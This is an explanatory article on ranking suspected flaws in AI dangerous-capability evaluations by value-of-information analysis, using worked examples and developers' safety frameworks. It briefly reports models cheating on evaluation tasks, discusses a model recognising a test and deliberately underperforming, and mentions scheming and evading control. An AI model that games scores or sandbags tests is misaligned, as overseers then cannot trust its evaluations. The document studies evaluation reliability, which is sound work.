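# Deciding which suspected flaws in an AI evaluation are worth auditing, by their expected effect on deployment decisions

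## Evaluation audits, capability thresholds and the value of information

An evaluation audit checks whether the result of an AI test is correct and means what its users think it means. AI developers and outside testers run many evaluations before a model's release, and they rarely have time to investigate every suspected flaw. Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory, offers a way to choose which flaws to audit. It estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the people making it first learned a particular fact. Health economists use it to decide which medical research to fund. For AI evaluations, it would rank suspected flaws by how much auditing each one could improve the decision about whether to deploy a model.

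### Dangerous-capability evaluations and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice plan a biological attack. Companies run these tests on their own models, and governments run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built one of the largest teams to do so. In many evaluations, the model attempts a set of tasks and a program grades the results. Others are experiments with people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes "uplift" studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, in which participants write attack plans with or without the model's help and specialists grade the plans to see whether the help made a material difference.

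Testers also work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for instance by giving it better tools or more computing time. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with good ones, so *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a model is.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) includes thresholds from Amazon and other companies. A model would meet one of Amazon's thresholds if it gave a moderately skilled person material help, beyond what public tools offer, in discovering valuable new software vulnerabilities and automating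 attacks on them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks commonly call for an evaluation before the developer adds safeguards, then an analysis of the risk that remains once they are in place. In Microsoft's framework, a low or medium rating allows deployment under the company's ordinary rules, while a high or critical rating leads to further review and mitigations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) leaves the release decision to a company's own risk assessment, safeguard tests and governance review, rather than to thresholds alone.

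### What an audit involves

A suspected flaw in an evaluation is a possible defect whose presence or size is uncertain. There are many such flaws. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) draws on around 100 publications about the limitations of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models.

An auditor of a set of tasks reads the instructions the model received and the code that graded its answers, then re-runs or re-scores whatever looks wrong. The hard part is deciding whether the model or the test caused a failure. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) defines a finding as a gap between what the prompt specifies and what the hidden tests require. If the model misread a clear prompt, the failure is not a finding.

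AI systems now do much of this work, and they find many flaws. In *Veritas* (2026), one AI agent read the grading programs of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and a second agent tried to refute the first agent's findings. Running the disputed cases showed that the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with a piece missing. Both benchmarks measure general ability, so these rates may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests, but they are a reason not to assume that a grader works because nobody has complained about it.

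Such checks can be very cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of auditing 50 complex tasks with five models at under $15, although experts still had to review the findings. Other audits cost far more. Testers may have to repeat an evaluation with a larger budget to find out whether weak elicitation has hidden a capability. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some frontier evaluations already need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while release cycles leave less time to run them. Lack of access can also limit audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems.

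*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to mean outside assessment of a company's systems, practices, and safety and security claims. An evaluation audit covers only one evaluation and what follows from its result.

### When a finding matters

Auditing the biggest suspected flaw first is often the wrong policy, because an audit has value for a decision only if one of its possible findings would change that decision. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental management, explains that a measurement that confirms the planned action has had no value for the decision, even if it raises expectations of success, because the manager would have done the same thing without it.

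Results from TLO, a long simulated cyberattack, illustrate this. No model from before 2026 completed the whole attack, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the first full completion as the boundary. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later evaluation found six of ten. Both results put the model past the boundary, although the second was double the first. For a model with no completions, a single attempt wrongly graded as complete would be enough to move it across the boundary.

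So the size of a flaw matters relative to the margin, which is the distance between the threshold and the best estimate of a model's capability, corrected for expected flaws. METR, a nonprofit research group, had a comfortable margin when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR expresses a model's autonomy as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, which rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR dropped seven tasks it judged problematic. Counting the model's cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes.

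METR kept its conclusion despite errors of 28% and 42%, which would look alarming in a list of defects. Its pessimistic projection for the following six months reached only 13 hours 25 minutes, and it considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophes it was assessing. Raising the projection by the full 42% would bring it to about 19 hours.

How cheating was scored mattered far more a few models later. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate for that model was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Whether the model crossed any threshold between those two numbers would depend on the scoring rule, so an audit of that rule would be very valuable.

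A review can also find weak evidence for a conclusion without overturning it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as very low. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. The review did not change the verdict on that model. Its recommendations for better surveys may be more valuable, since judgements about later models could rest on such surveys.

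Sometimes it is unclear whether a decision depends on the evidence. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) and cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy or had meant it as research. If it was only research, an error in it could not have changed the deployment. This is one reason *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before anyone builds it.

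### Origins and vocabulary

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out much of the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), where they calculated what a sample would be worth to a decision maker before it was collected. Ronald Howard's article "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) credits Howard with defining the value of perfect information as the most a decision maker would pay to have it before acting. Karl Claxton and other economists later brought the method into health technology assessment (HTA), which appraises medical treatments to decide which ones a health system should pay for. In 2002 Claxton, Mark Sculpher and Michael Drummond published a framework for NICE, the body that makes these appraisals in England.

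Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the three quantities from this tradition that are most useful here much as follows. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding, and no audit can be worth more than that. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one uncertain quantity exactly, such as the size of one flaw. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular, imperfect investigation. "Expected" means averaged over the investigation's possible findings, weighted by how likely each seems today. Before subtracting costs, none of the three can be negative, because a decision maker can always ignore what they learn.

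### A two-state example

Suppose a developer has run a dangerous-capability evaluation, knows it may be flawed, and judges that the model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold. The developer can deploy the model with ordinary safeguards or hold it back. Deploying a model that is above the threshold leaves it under-protected and causes a loss of 10 units. Needlessly holding back a model that is below the threshold causes a loss of 1 unit. The other two combinations cause no loss.

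Deploying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and holding has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so holding is the better choice for now. A developer who knew which side of the threshold the model was on would always choose correctly and lose nothing. The EVPI is therefore 0.8, and no audit that cost more than that would be worth running for this decision.

The two options are equally good when the chance *p* of being above the threshold satisfies 10*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. The developer should deploy if *p* is lower. An audit can change the decision only if it could lower *p* from 20% to below 9%.

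Suppose an imperfect audit detects 80% of models above the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those below it. Of 1,000 models in the same position, 200 would be above the threshold and 800 below.

- The audit flags 160 of the 200 and 80 of the 800. Two thirds of the flagged models really are above the threshold, so the developer goes on holding them, and the 80 needless holds cost 80 units.
- The audit clears the other 760, of which 40 are above the threshold. That is 5.3%, less than the break-even figure, so the developer deploys them all. The 40 mistakes cost 400 units.

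The total is 480 units across 1,000 models, or 0.48 each. Without the audit the expected loss was 0.8, so the EVSI is 0.32.

All of that gain comes from permitting deployments. The developer would have held every model without the audit, so a flag changes nothing. The audit lets the developer deploy 720 safe models without delay, but also leads it to deploy 40 dangerous ones with too little protection. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumed losses. If the loss from deploying a dangerous model were more than 18 units instead of 10, the developer would hold the cleared models too, and the audit would be worth nothing.

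Audits can also make a decision stricter. In the table, the audit and the original costs stay the same, and only the initial chance that the model is above the threshold changes.

| Chance of being above | Best choice without the audit | EVPI | Expected loss with the audit | EVSI | Result that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | None |
| 5% | Deploy | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.305 | A flag, which stops the deployment |
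| 20% | Hold | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | A clear result, which permits it |
| 50% | Hold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | None |

The audit is worth nearly as much at 5% as at 20%, but for the opposite reason. Outside a range of roughly 1.2% to 31%, neither audit result would change the developer's decision, so the EVSI is zero even though the EVPI is not.

The detection rate alone is a poor guide to an audit's quality. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that how much evidence a clean test result provides depends on how differently the test behaves for safe and unsafe models. Kaur's example of a weak procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Used as an audit in the 20% case, it would catch more dangerous models than the audit above. But 14% of the models it cleared would still be above the threshold, so the developer would hold them all and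 the audit would have no value.

This example has only one unknown, so its EVPI and EVPPI are equal. A real evaluation may have a dozen suspected flaws, each with its own EVPPI.

### How far the method has reached AI evaluations

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have done the whole calculation for suspected flaws in a dangerous-capability evaluation, though several works have done parts of it. Bova and colleagues present their model as a structured way of thinking about the value of information from dangerous-capability testing. It gives the chance that a set of tests will miss a threshold crossing, but it deliberately leaves out harms, so it cannot estimate the harm from a missed crossing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists methods for ranking cyber-capability evaluations by their importance to society as future work.

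*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to using the full value-of-information vocabulary, though it concerns business software and its cases are synthetic. To decide which trial deployments a company should fund, it uses the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as an upper bound and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for the specific experiment. In *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a simulated organisation of people and AI agents uses EVSI to decide whether to buy 0, 1, 4 or 16 audit labels at a time. Its performance depended strongly on its starting beliefs, and with no initial feedback it could stop buying information altogether. A developer who starts out too confident in an evaluation could likewise stop auditing it. *CruxBench* (2026) mentions earlier forecasting work that used experts' estimates to value information bearing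 on existential risk from AI.

Other researchers test whether the evidence settles a decision, but don't estimate how much settling it would be worth. In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study companies that assign language models to different kinds of work. They check whether the best assignment stays the same under the least favourable scores the evidence allows, and pay for more evaluation only where it changes. With the measurement error they found in real data, the evidence settled just 1 of 210 cases. In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) look for candidates, mostly in toxicology and materials science, that have identical benchmark results but call for different actions.

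AISI's stopping tool, optstop, ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In trials, it avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. A more precise estimate does not necessarily improve the decision, since a rough one may be enough for a model far below a threshold. More runs also won't expose a broken grader. Khosravi and Huo make the same point about random re-evaluations, which correct for bias in which requests get scored but not for flaws in the scoring itself.

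The nearest complete calculation comes from medicine. In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) took a model that predicts death after a heart attack and asked whether doctors should use it or treat everyone aggressively. Using the model was slightly better in a sample of 500 patients, but when the researchers resampled those patients 10,000 times, treating everyone was better in 24% of the resamples. The EVPI was tiny for each treatment decision, but across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year it was equivalent to correctly identifying 400 more patients who would otherwise die. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) extended the method to EVSI, which estimates the value of a validation study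 of a given size. Both papers start from patient records with known outcomes. A developer considering a dangerous-capability evaluation has no comparable record of models released above a threshold, and has to rely on expert judgement for much of the probability and harm of a wrong decision.

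## Writing down the deployment decision and the cost of getting it wrong

Real deployment decisions are more complicated than the two-state example, which assumed that a developer had two options and would act on whatever the audit found. Before valuing an audit, an analyst has to write down who makes the decision, when, between which options, and how a test result would affect the choice. The analyst also has to estimate the loss from each possible wrong choice.

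### What the safety frameworks specify

Developers' safety frameworks contain answers to some of these questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the document, but no replacement appears to have come out by early December.

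| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An "appropriate governance function", not named |
| When | In a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if a significantly more capable model comes out in between | Before each deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after substantial changes |
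| How evidence counts | An argument from all the evidence, with no preset tests | Preset scores on automated tests, then judgement | Alert thresholds based on tests and expert opinion, then judgement |
| What a crossing leads to | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at the "Critical" level | Safeguards, and a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

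An audit's finding has to reach the person who decides. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the chief executive can decide without the group. If an audit changes only the group's recommendation, its value depends on how likely the chief executive is to follow that recommendation. Outsiders have even less information about how Google DeepMind decides. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

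The finding also has to arrive in time. When Anthropic sends a risk report to outside reviewers, they receive it at about the same time as the board, which is normally after the chief executive has approved it, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the full review finished before the board sees the report. Until then, much of what reviewers find will come too late for the decision in the report and can only affect later ones. (Waiting for an audit has its own cost, which belongs with the choice among audits.)

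There are usually at least four options:

- release with standard safeguards;
- release with stronger safeguards, such as stricter refusals, closer monitoring or vetted users;
- internal use only;
- hold, which may mean stopping development as well as release.

Developers also combine deployment options. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public but gave some outsiders access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

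Restricting a model to internal use is a safer fallback for some dangers than for others. It removes most of the danger that outsiders will misuse the model, and Google DeepMind requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment. But if the model could evade human control, its use inside the company may be the main problem. An error in a test of that ability therefore affects more of the deployment options than an error in a test of whether the model helps novices make weapons.

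### Numerical thresholds and judgement

Numerical decision rules are the easiest to analyse. If a developer strengthens safeguards whenever a model solves more than 50% of the tasks, an analyst only has to estimate how likely an audit is to move the score across 50%.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to this, though none of the three works exactly this way. Its automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a "deep dive", which could be a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group can consider how robust the evaluation's methods are, so an audit's findings can officially influence the decision.

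Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, quotes the framework's glossary, where an alert means that a critical level "may be reached in the foreseeable future". An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan. The plan may include moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable.

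Anthropic has moved furthest from numerical criteria. It stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024, and dropped a requirement for a sixfold scaling buffer because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Its thresholds are now written descriptions. A model crosses the one for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. That definition contains numbers, but no single test produces them. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold in an earlier version of the policy, but admitted that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

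An audit is harder to value when decision-makers rely on judgement. The analyst needs to estimate how likely they are to choose each option after each possible finding, given everything else they know. The analyst can assume they will choose the best option given all the evidence, but this requires a probability distribution for the model's true capability that accounts for how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. For example, if the answers to two benchmarks leaked from the same website, the second benchmark adds little evidence to the first.

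The other approach is to ask the decision-makers, before the audit begins, to write down what they would do after each of three or four possible findings. Their answers may be unreliable, but if they give the same answer for every finding, the audit probably isn't worth running for that decision.

### A model near its threshold: GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

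The threshold is qualitative, and a model can meet it in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, and built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's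 protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with stronger safeguards. The company initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

The new benchmark was in effect an evaluation audit, since OpenAI built it to check one suspected flaw. Its value depends on what else OpenAI knew at the time. The company was already treating Astra as possibly Critical, so ruling out memorisation would not have changed much. Evidence that Astra had memorised its answers might have led to lighter restrictions. But in the expert tests Astra attacked previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it could hardly have memorised, and those tests match the threshold much more closely than a benchmark of known vulnerabilities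 does. If OpenAI already had those results, checking for contamination was unlikely to change the decision. *Path to Astra* does not give the order of the tests.

The written rule was also an imperfect guide to what OpenAI would do. At the Critical level, the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. An analyst who had listed only "halt" and "continue" as possible decisions would have missed the one OpenAI made.

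OpenAI also acted before it had decided that Astra was over the threshold. It had done much the same in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology. A developer that behaves this way changes its actions at some point below the official threshold, so an audit can matter even if no plausible finding would put the model over that threshold.

### Net benefit

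To compare options, an analyst needs to measure their good and bad effects in the same unit. An option's net benefit is its value minus its costs and harms. Only differences between options affect the choice, so an analyst comparing standard with stronger safeguards can ignore whatever both provide and doesn't need to know what the AI model is worth overall.

Health technology assessment has a standard way of combining health and money. Analysts measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and convert it to money at a fixed rate:

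net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × value of a QALY) − added cost

Suppose a new drug gives the average patient half a QALY more than the existing treatment and costs £10,000 more. If the health system values a QALY at £30,000, the drug's net benefit is £15,000 − £10,000 = £5,000 per patient, and the system should pay for it. If the system values a QALY at £15,000, the net benefit is −£2,500, and the system should not pay for it. In a system with a fixed budget, the value placed on a QALY is meant to reflect how much health the same money would produce if spent on other patients.

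AI developers have no agreed rate of this kind. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Treating these as equivalent would imply roughly $100 million per person. OpenAI presumably did not intend that, but any analyst ranking audits by value must choose a figure and should state it.

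The downsides of stronger safeguards are easier to estimate. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems.

The other side of the decision is the harm that the safeguards prevent. Suppose they cost $50 million a year and the disaster they guard against would do $100 billion of damage. They pay for themselves if they reduce its yearly probability by more than 1 in 2,000. No evaluation can measure a probability that small, so any estimate of the reduction has to come largely from expert judgement.

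The harm counted should also be limited to what the deployment adds. Both Google DeepMind and OpenAI allow for this. If another company has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second one may add little risk, and stronger safeguards on it would prevent less harm. OpenAI attaches conditions, including that its own safeguards remain more protective than the other company's.

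### Step losses and linear losses

A loss function measures how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. The two-state example used a step loss, which assigns a fixed loss to each kind of error, however far the model is from the threshold.

A linear loss grows in proportion to the model's distance from the threshold, so under-protecting a model 20 points above the threshold is 20 times as bad as under-protecting one that is one point above it.

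The two can lead to different actions on the same evidence. Suppose the threshold is 50 and both kinds of error are equally bad.

- Model A has a 60% chance of a true capability of 51 and a 40% chance of 35. It is probably above the threshold, so a step loss favours stronger safeguards. Its average is 44.6, so a linear loss favours standard ones.
- Model B has a 90% chance of 45 and a 10% chance of 99. It is probably below the threshold, so a step loss favours standard safeguards. Its average is 50.4, so a linear loss narrowly favours stronger ones.

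With a step loss, the decision depends only on the probability of being above the threshold, while with a linear loss that has the same slope on both sides, it depends only on the average. If the slope is steeper above the threshold than below it, the spread also matters, and greater uncertainty favours caution.

The choice of loss function also affects which audits look worthwhile. Suppose an audit shows that a model's true capability is 51 when everyone had thought it was 49. Under a step loss, that finding prevents the full loss from a wrong decision, so a step loss favours audits that settle close calls. Under a linear loss, it prevents very little loss because the two options are almost equally good that close to the threshold. A linear loss therefore favours audits that might uncover a large error.

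Harm to the public probably grows more or less gradually with capability, since solving the fiftieth task out of a hundred has no special effect on the world. Google DeepMind's latest version reflects this to a small extent by adding "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Part of a developer's loss is still a step, because a company that has promised stronger safeguards above a threshold breaks its promise as soon as a model crosses it, however narrowly. An analyst can represent this by adding a fixed penalty to a linear loss. Neither shape works well for catastrophes, where a small probability of an enormous loss can dominate the calculation.

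### Whose losses count

In health economics, the perspective of an analysis determines whose gains and losses it counts. A study may count only what a treatment costs the health system, or it may also count effects on patients' families and employers. In AI, different perspectives can produce very different totals, because a developer pays for delays and safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

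In the two-state example with a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold, the audit was worth 0.32 units, assuming the developer cared about all the harm. If the developer instead counts only a tenth of the harm, deploying a dangerous model is a loss of 1 unit for the developer and 10 for the public. Both still count a needless hold as a loss of 1.

| | Loss the developer counts | Loss the public counts |
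|---|---|---|
| Without the audit, the developer deploys | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| With the audit, it holds flagged models and deploys the rest | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Value of the audit | 0.08 | 1.52 |

The audit is worth 19 times as much to the public as to the developer. If it cost 0.2 units, the developer would not pay for it, though the public would gain far more than that. The audit also now stops some deployments instead of permitting them.

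A developer's ranking of audits may be sensible for the developer but leave out the ones the public needs most. This is a reason for governments or independent bodies to pay for some audits and choose which ones to run.

Anthropic says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large, though its own executives make that judgment. It also argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. If that is right, holding a model back harms the public as well as the company, and an analyst should include that harm. Because the argument suits Anthropic, someone outside the company should preferably make the estimate.

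### Decision-makers who ignore the findings

Even an accurate audit of a serious flaw is worth nothing to a decision if the decision-maker would ignore every finding. The audit's value depends on the difference each possible finding would make, which is the expected net benefit of what the decision-maker would do after hearing it minus that of what they would have done anyway, both calculated given that finding. The value is the sum of these differences, each weighted by the probability of its finding. If the action is always the same, every difference is zero.

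An audit's value falls in proportion to the chance that the developer won't act on its result. In the 20% case, only a clear result changed the decision. If the developer were only 50% likely to act on a clear result, the audit's value would fall from 0.32 to 0.16.

An audit can do harm if people respond badly to what they learn. The rule that EVSI is never negative assumes that they respond sensibly. A sensible developer would ignore Kaur's weak procedure, because it flagged safe models nearly as often as unsafe ones. In the 20% case, a developer that deployed whenever the procedure gave a clear result would have an expected loss of 0.88 instead of 0.80, so the audit would be worth −0.08.

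Commitments made in advance can make a decision-maker more responsive to evaluation results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its current commitments to delay apply in fewer situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures. It may still pause in other situations, but has not promised to. An analyst valuing an audit of an Anthropic evaluation would therefore have to estimate how likely each situation is and what the company would do in it.

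### The running example

The rest of the calculation uses one invented case. A developer tested a new model on a set of cyberattack tasks, and it solved 42% of them. The capability threshold is 50%. At the release review, the chief executive will choose between standard and stronger safeguards. The chief executive could also limit the model to internal use or hold it back entirely, but we assume both options are clearly worse here.

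Call the model's true capability *c*. This is the percentage of tasks it would solve if the test had no flaws. Standard safeguards are better than stronger ones by $1 million a year for each point that *c* lies below 50, and worse by the same amount for each point above:

net benefit of standard over stronger safeguards = $1 million × (50 − *c*) per year

These figures could arise if stronger safeguards cost $50 million a year in computing and interrupted work, and prevented $1 million of expected harm a year for each point of capability. That is equivalent to reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 100,000 per point. The threshold is 50 points because that is where the harm prevented equals the cost.

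| True capability | Standard compared with stronger, per year | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $20 million better | Standard |
| 42% | $8 million better | Standard |
| 50% | Equal | Either |
| 55% | $5 million worse | Stronger |
| 70% | $20 million worse | Stronger |

The chief executive counts all of the harm, including harm to the public. After any audit, the chief executive will choose the option with the higher expected net benefit. Because the loss is linear with the same slope on both sides of 50, that option is standard safeguards if the average estimate of *c* is below 50 and stronger safeguards if it is above 50.

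Taken at face value, the score of 42% leaves a margin of 8 points and favours standard safeguards by $8 million a year. If the developer were certain that the score was right, an audit would be worth nothing. But the developer suspects that the test has several flaws, some of which may have made the model look less capable than it is.

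## Describing each suspected flaw as an uncertain error

To decide whether any of these flaws deserves an audit, the developer first has to list them and estimate how far each one may have moved the score. An estimate such as "the grader probably lowered the model's score by about 3 points, but it could have lowered it by 8 or not at all" can be used in a calculation, while "the grader may be broken" is too vague. Statisticians call an uncertain error of this kind a discrepancy term. Each suspected flaw gets its own term, with an average and a spread.

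### Listing the flaws step by step

An evaluation reaches its conclusion through a series of steps, and an error can enter at any of them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed these steps in 445 academic benchmarks for language models, with the help of 29 experts. For each benchmark, they recorded the ability it was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims its creators made from the results. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness in at least one of these.

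The same approach suits dangerous-capability evaluations, with an extra step for how testers set up the model.

| Step | Suspected flaw | Effect on the score | Connection with other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Contamination: the model saw tasks or answers in training | Too high | Helps the model pass faulty grading tests |
| Tasks | Tasks easier or harder than the work they stand for | Either | Also distorts the inference to real capability |
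| Set-up and elicitation | Poor tools, too few attempts or too little computing time | Too low | Hard to tell apart from deliberate failure |
| Set-up and elicitation | The model recognises the test and holds back | Too low | Better tools may not help |
| Grading | Tests reject correct solutions | Too low | Costs a contaminated model less |
| Grading | Tests accept wrong solutions | Too high | Rewards cheating |
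| Aggregation | Too few tasks or runs | Either | Usually none |
| Inference | Success on the tasks does not carry over to real targets | Either | Depends on which tasks the testers chose |

Tasks can make a score misleading even if they contain no mistakes. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. A benchmark of cyberattack tasks could have a similar bias if it included only targets that a person can break into within an afternoon.

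Faults in the computer environment can lower or raise a score. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes two from Terminal-Bench 2, which tests how well models work at a command line. One task depended on a live YouTube video that might fail to load. Another left installation files in place that made cheating possible.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot because nothing looks broken. Bean and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers ran the same tasks many times and found that the highest scores came from answers the models seldom produced, so the models could do the tasks but usually didn't. An evaluation that allowed one attempt per task would record most of these tasks as failures, while an attacker could keep trying. Formatting requirements can also hide ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a particular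 structure, which some models have trouble producing.

A model that recognises a test may deliberately fail it, and its low score then looks like a lack of ability. More tools and computing time might not raise its score, so an audit that only improves elicitation could miss the problem. The analyst also has to avoid counting the same missing points twice, under both weak elicitation and deliberate failure.

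Grading errors are often easy to confirm once someone looks. For one question on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that uses images, the answer key lists a royal palace as the original location of a fresco that Fra Angelico painted for a convent, so a model that answers correctly loses the point. A task on another benchmark, Toolathlon, requires three researchers' names, but the grader checks only two.

Aggregation covers how individual results become a score. This includes how cheating is scored, which made a large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also includes accounting for chance, which benchmark creators often fail to do. Only 16% of those in the review reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.

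The last step is to infer from the score what the model could do in the world. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In the running example, true capability *c* refers only to the test's own tasks, so an error in this step would change the $1 million of harm that the developer attached to each point, but not *c*.

### The discrepancy method

Health economists have a similar problem with their own calculations. They build "models" (here meaning calculations, not AI systems) that predict what a treatment will cost and how much health it will produce. Nobody ever observes the true total for both options, so the analyst cannot measure the error directly. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, start from a simple equation:

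true value = calculated value + discrepancy

Judging the whole discrepancy at once is very hard, so the method divides the calculation into small steps. It adds a discrepancy term to each step whose output might not be exactly right even if its inputs were.

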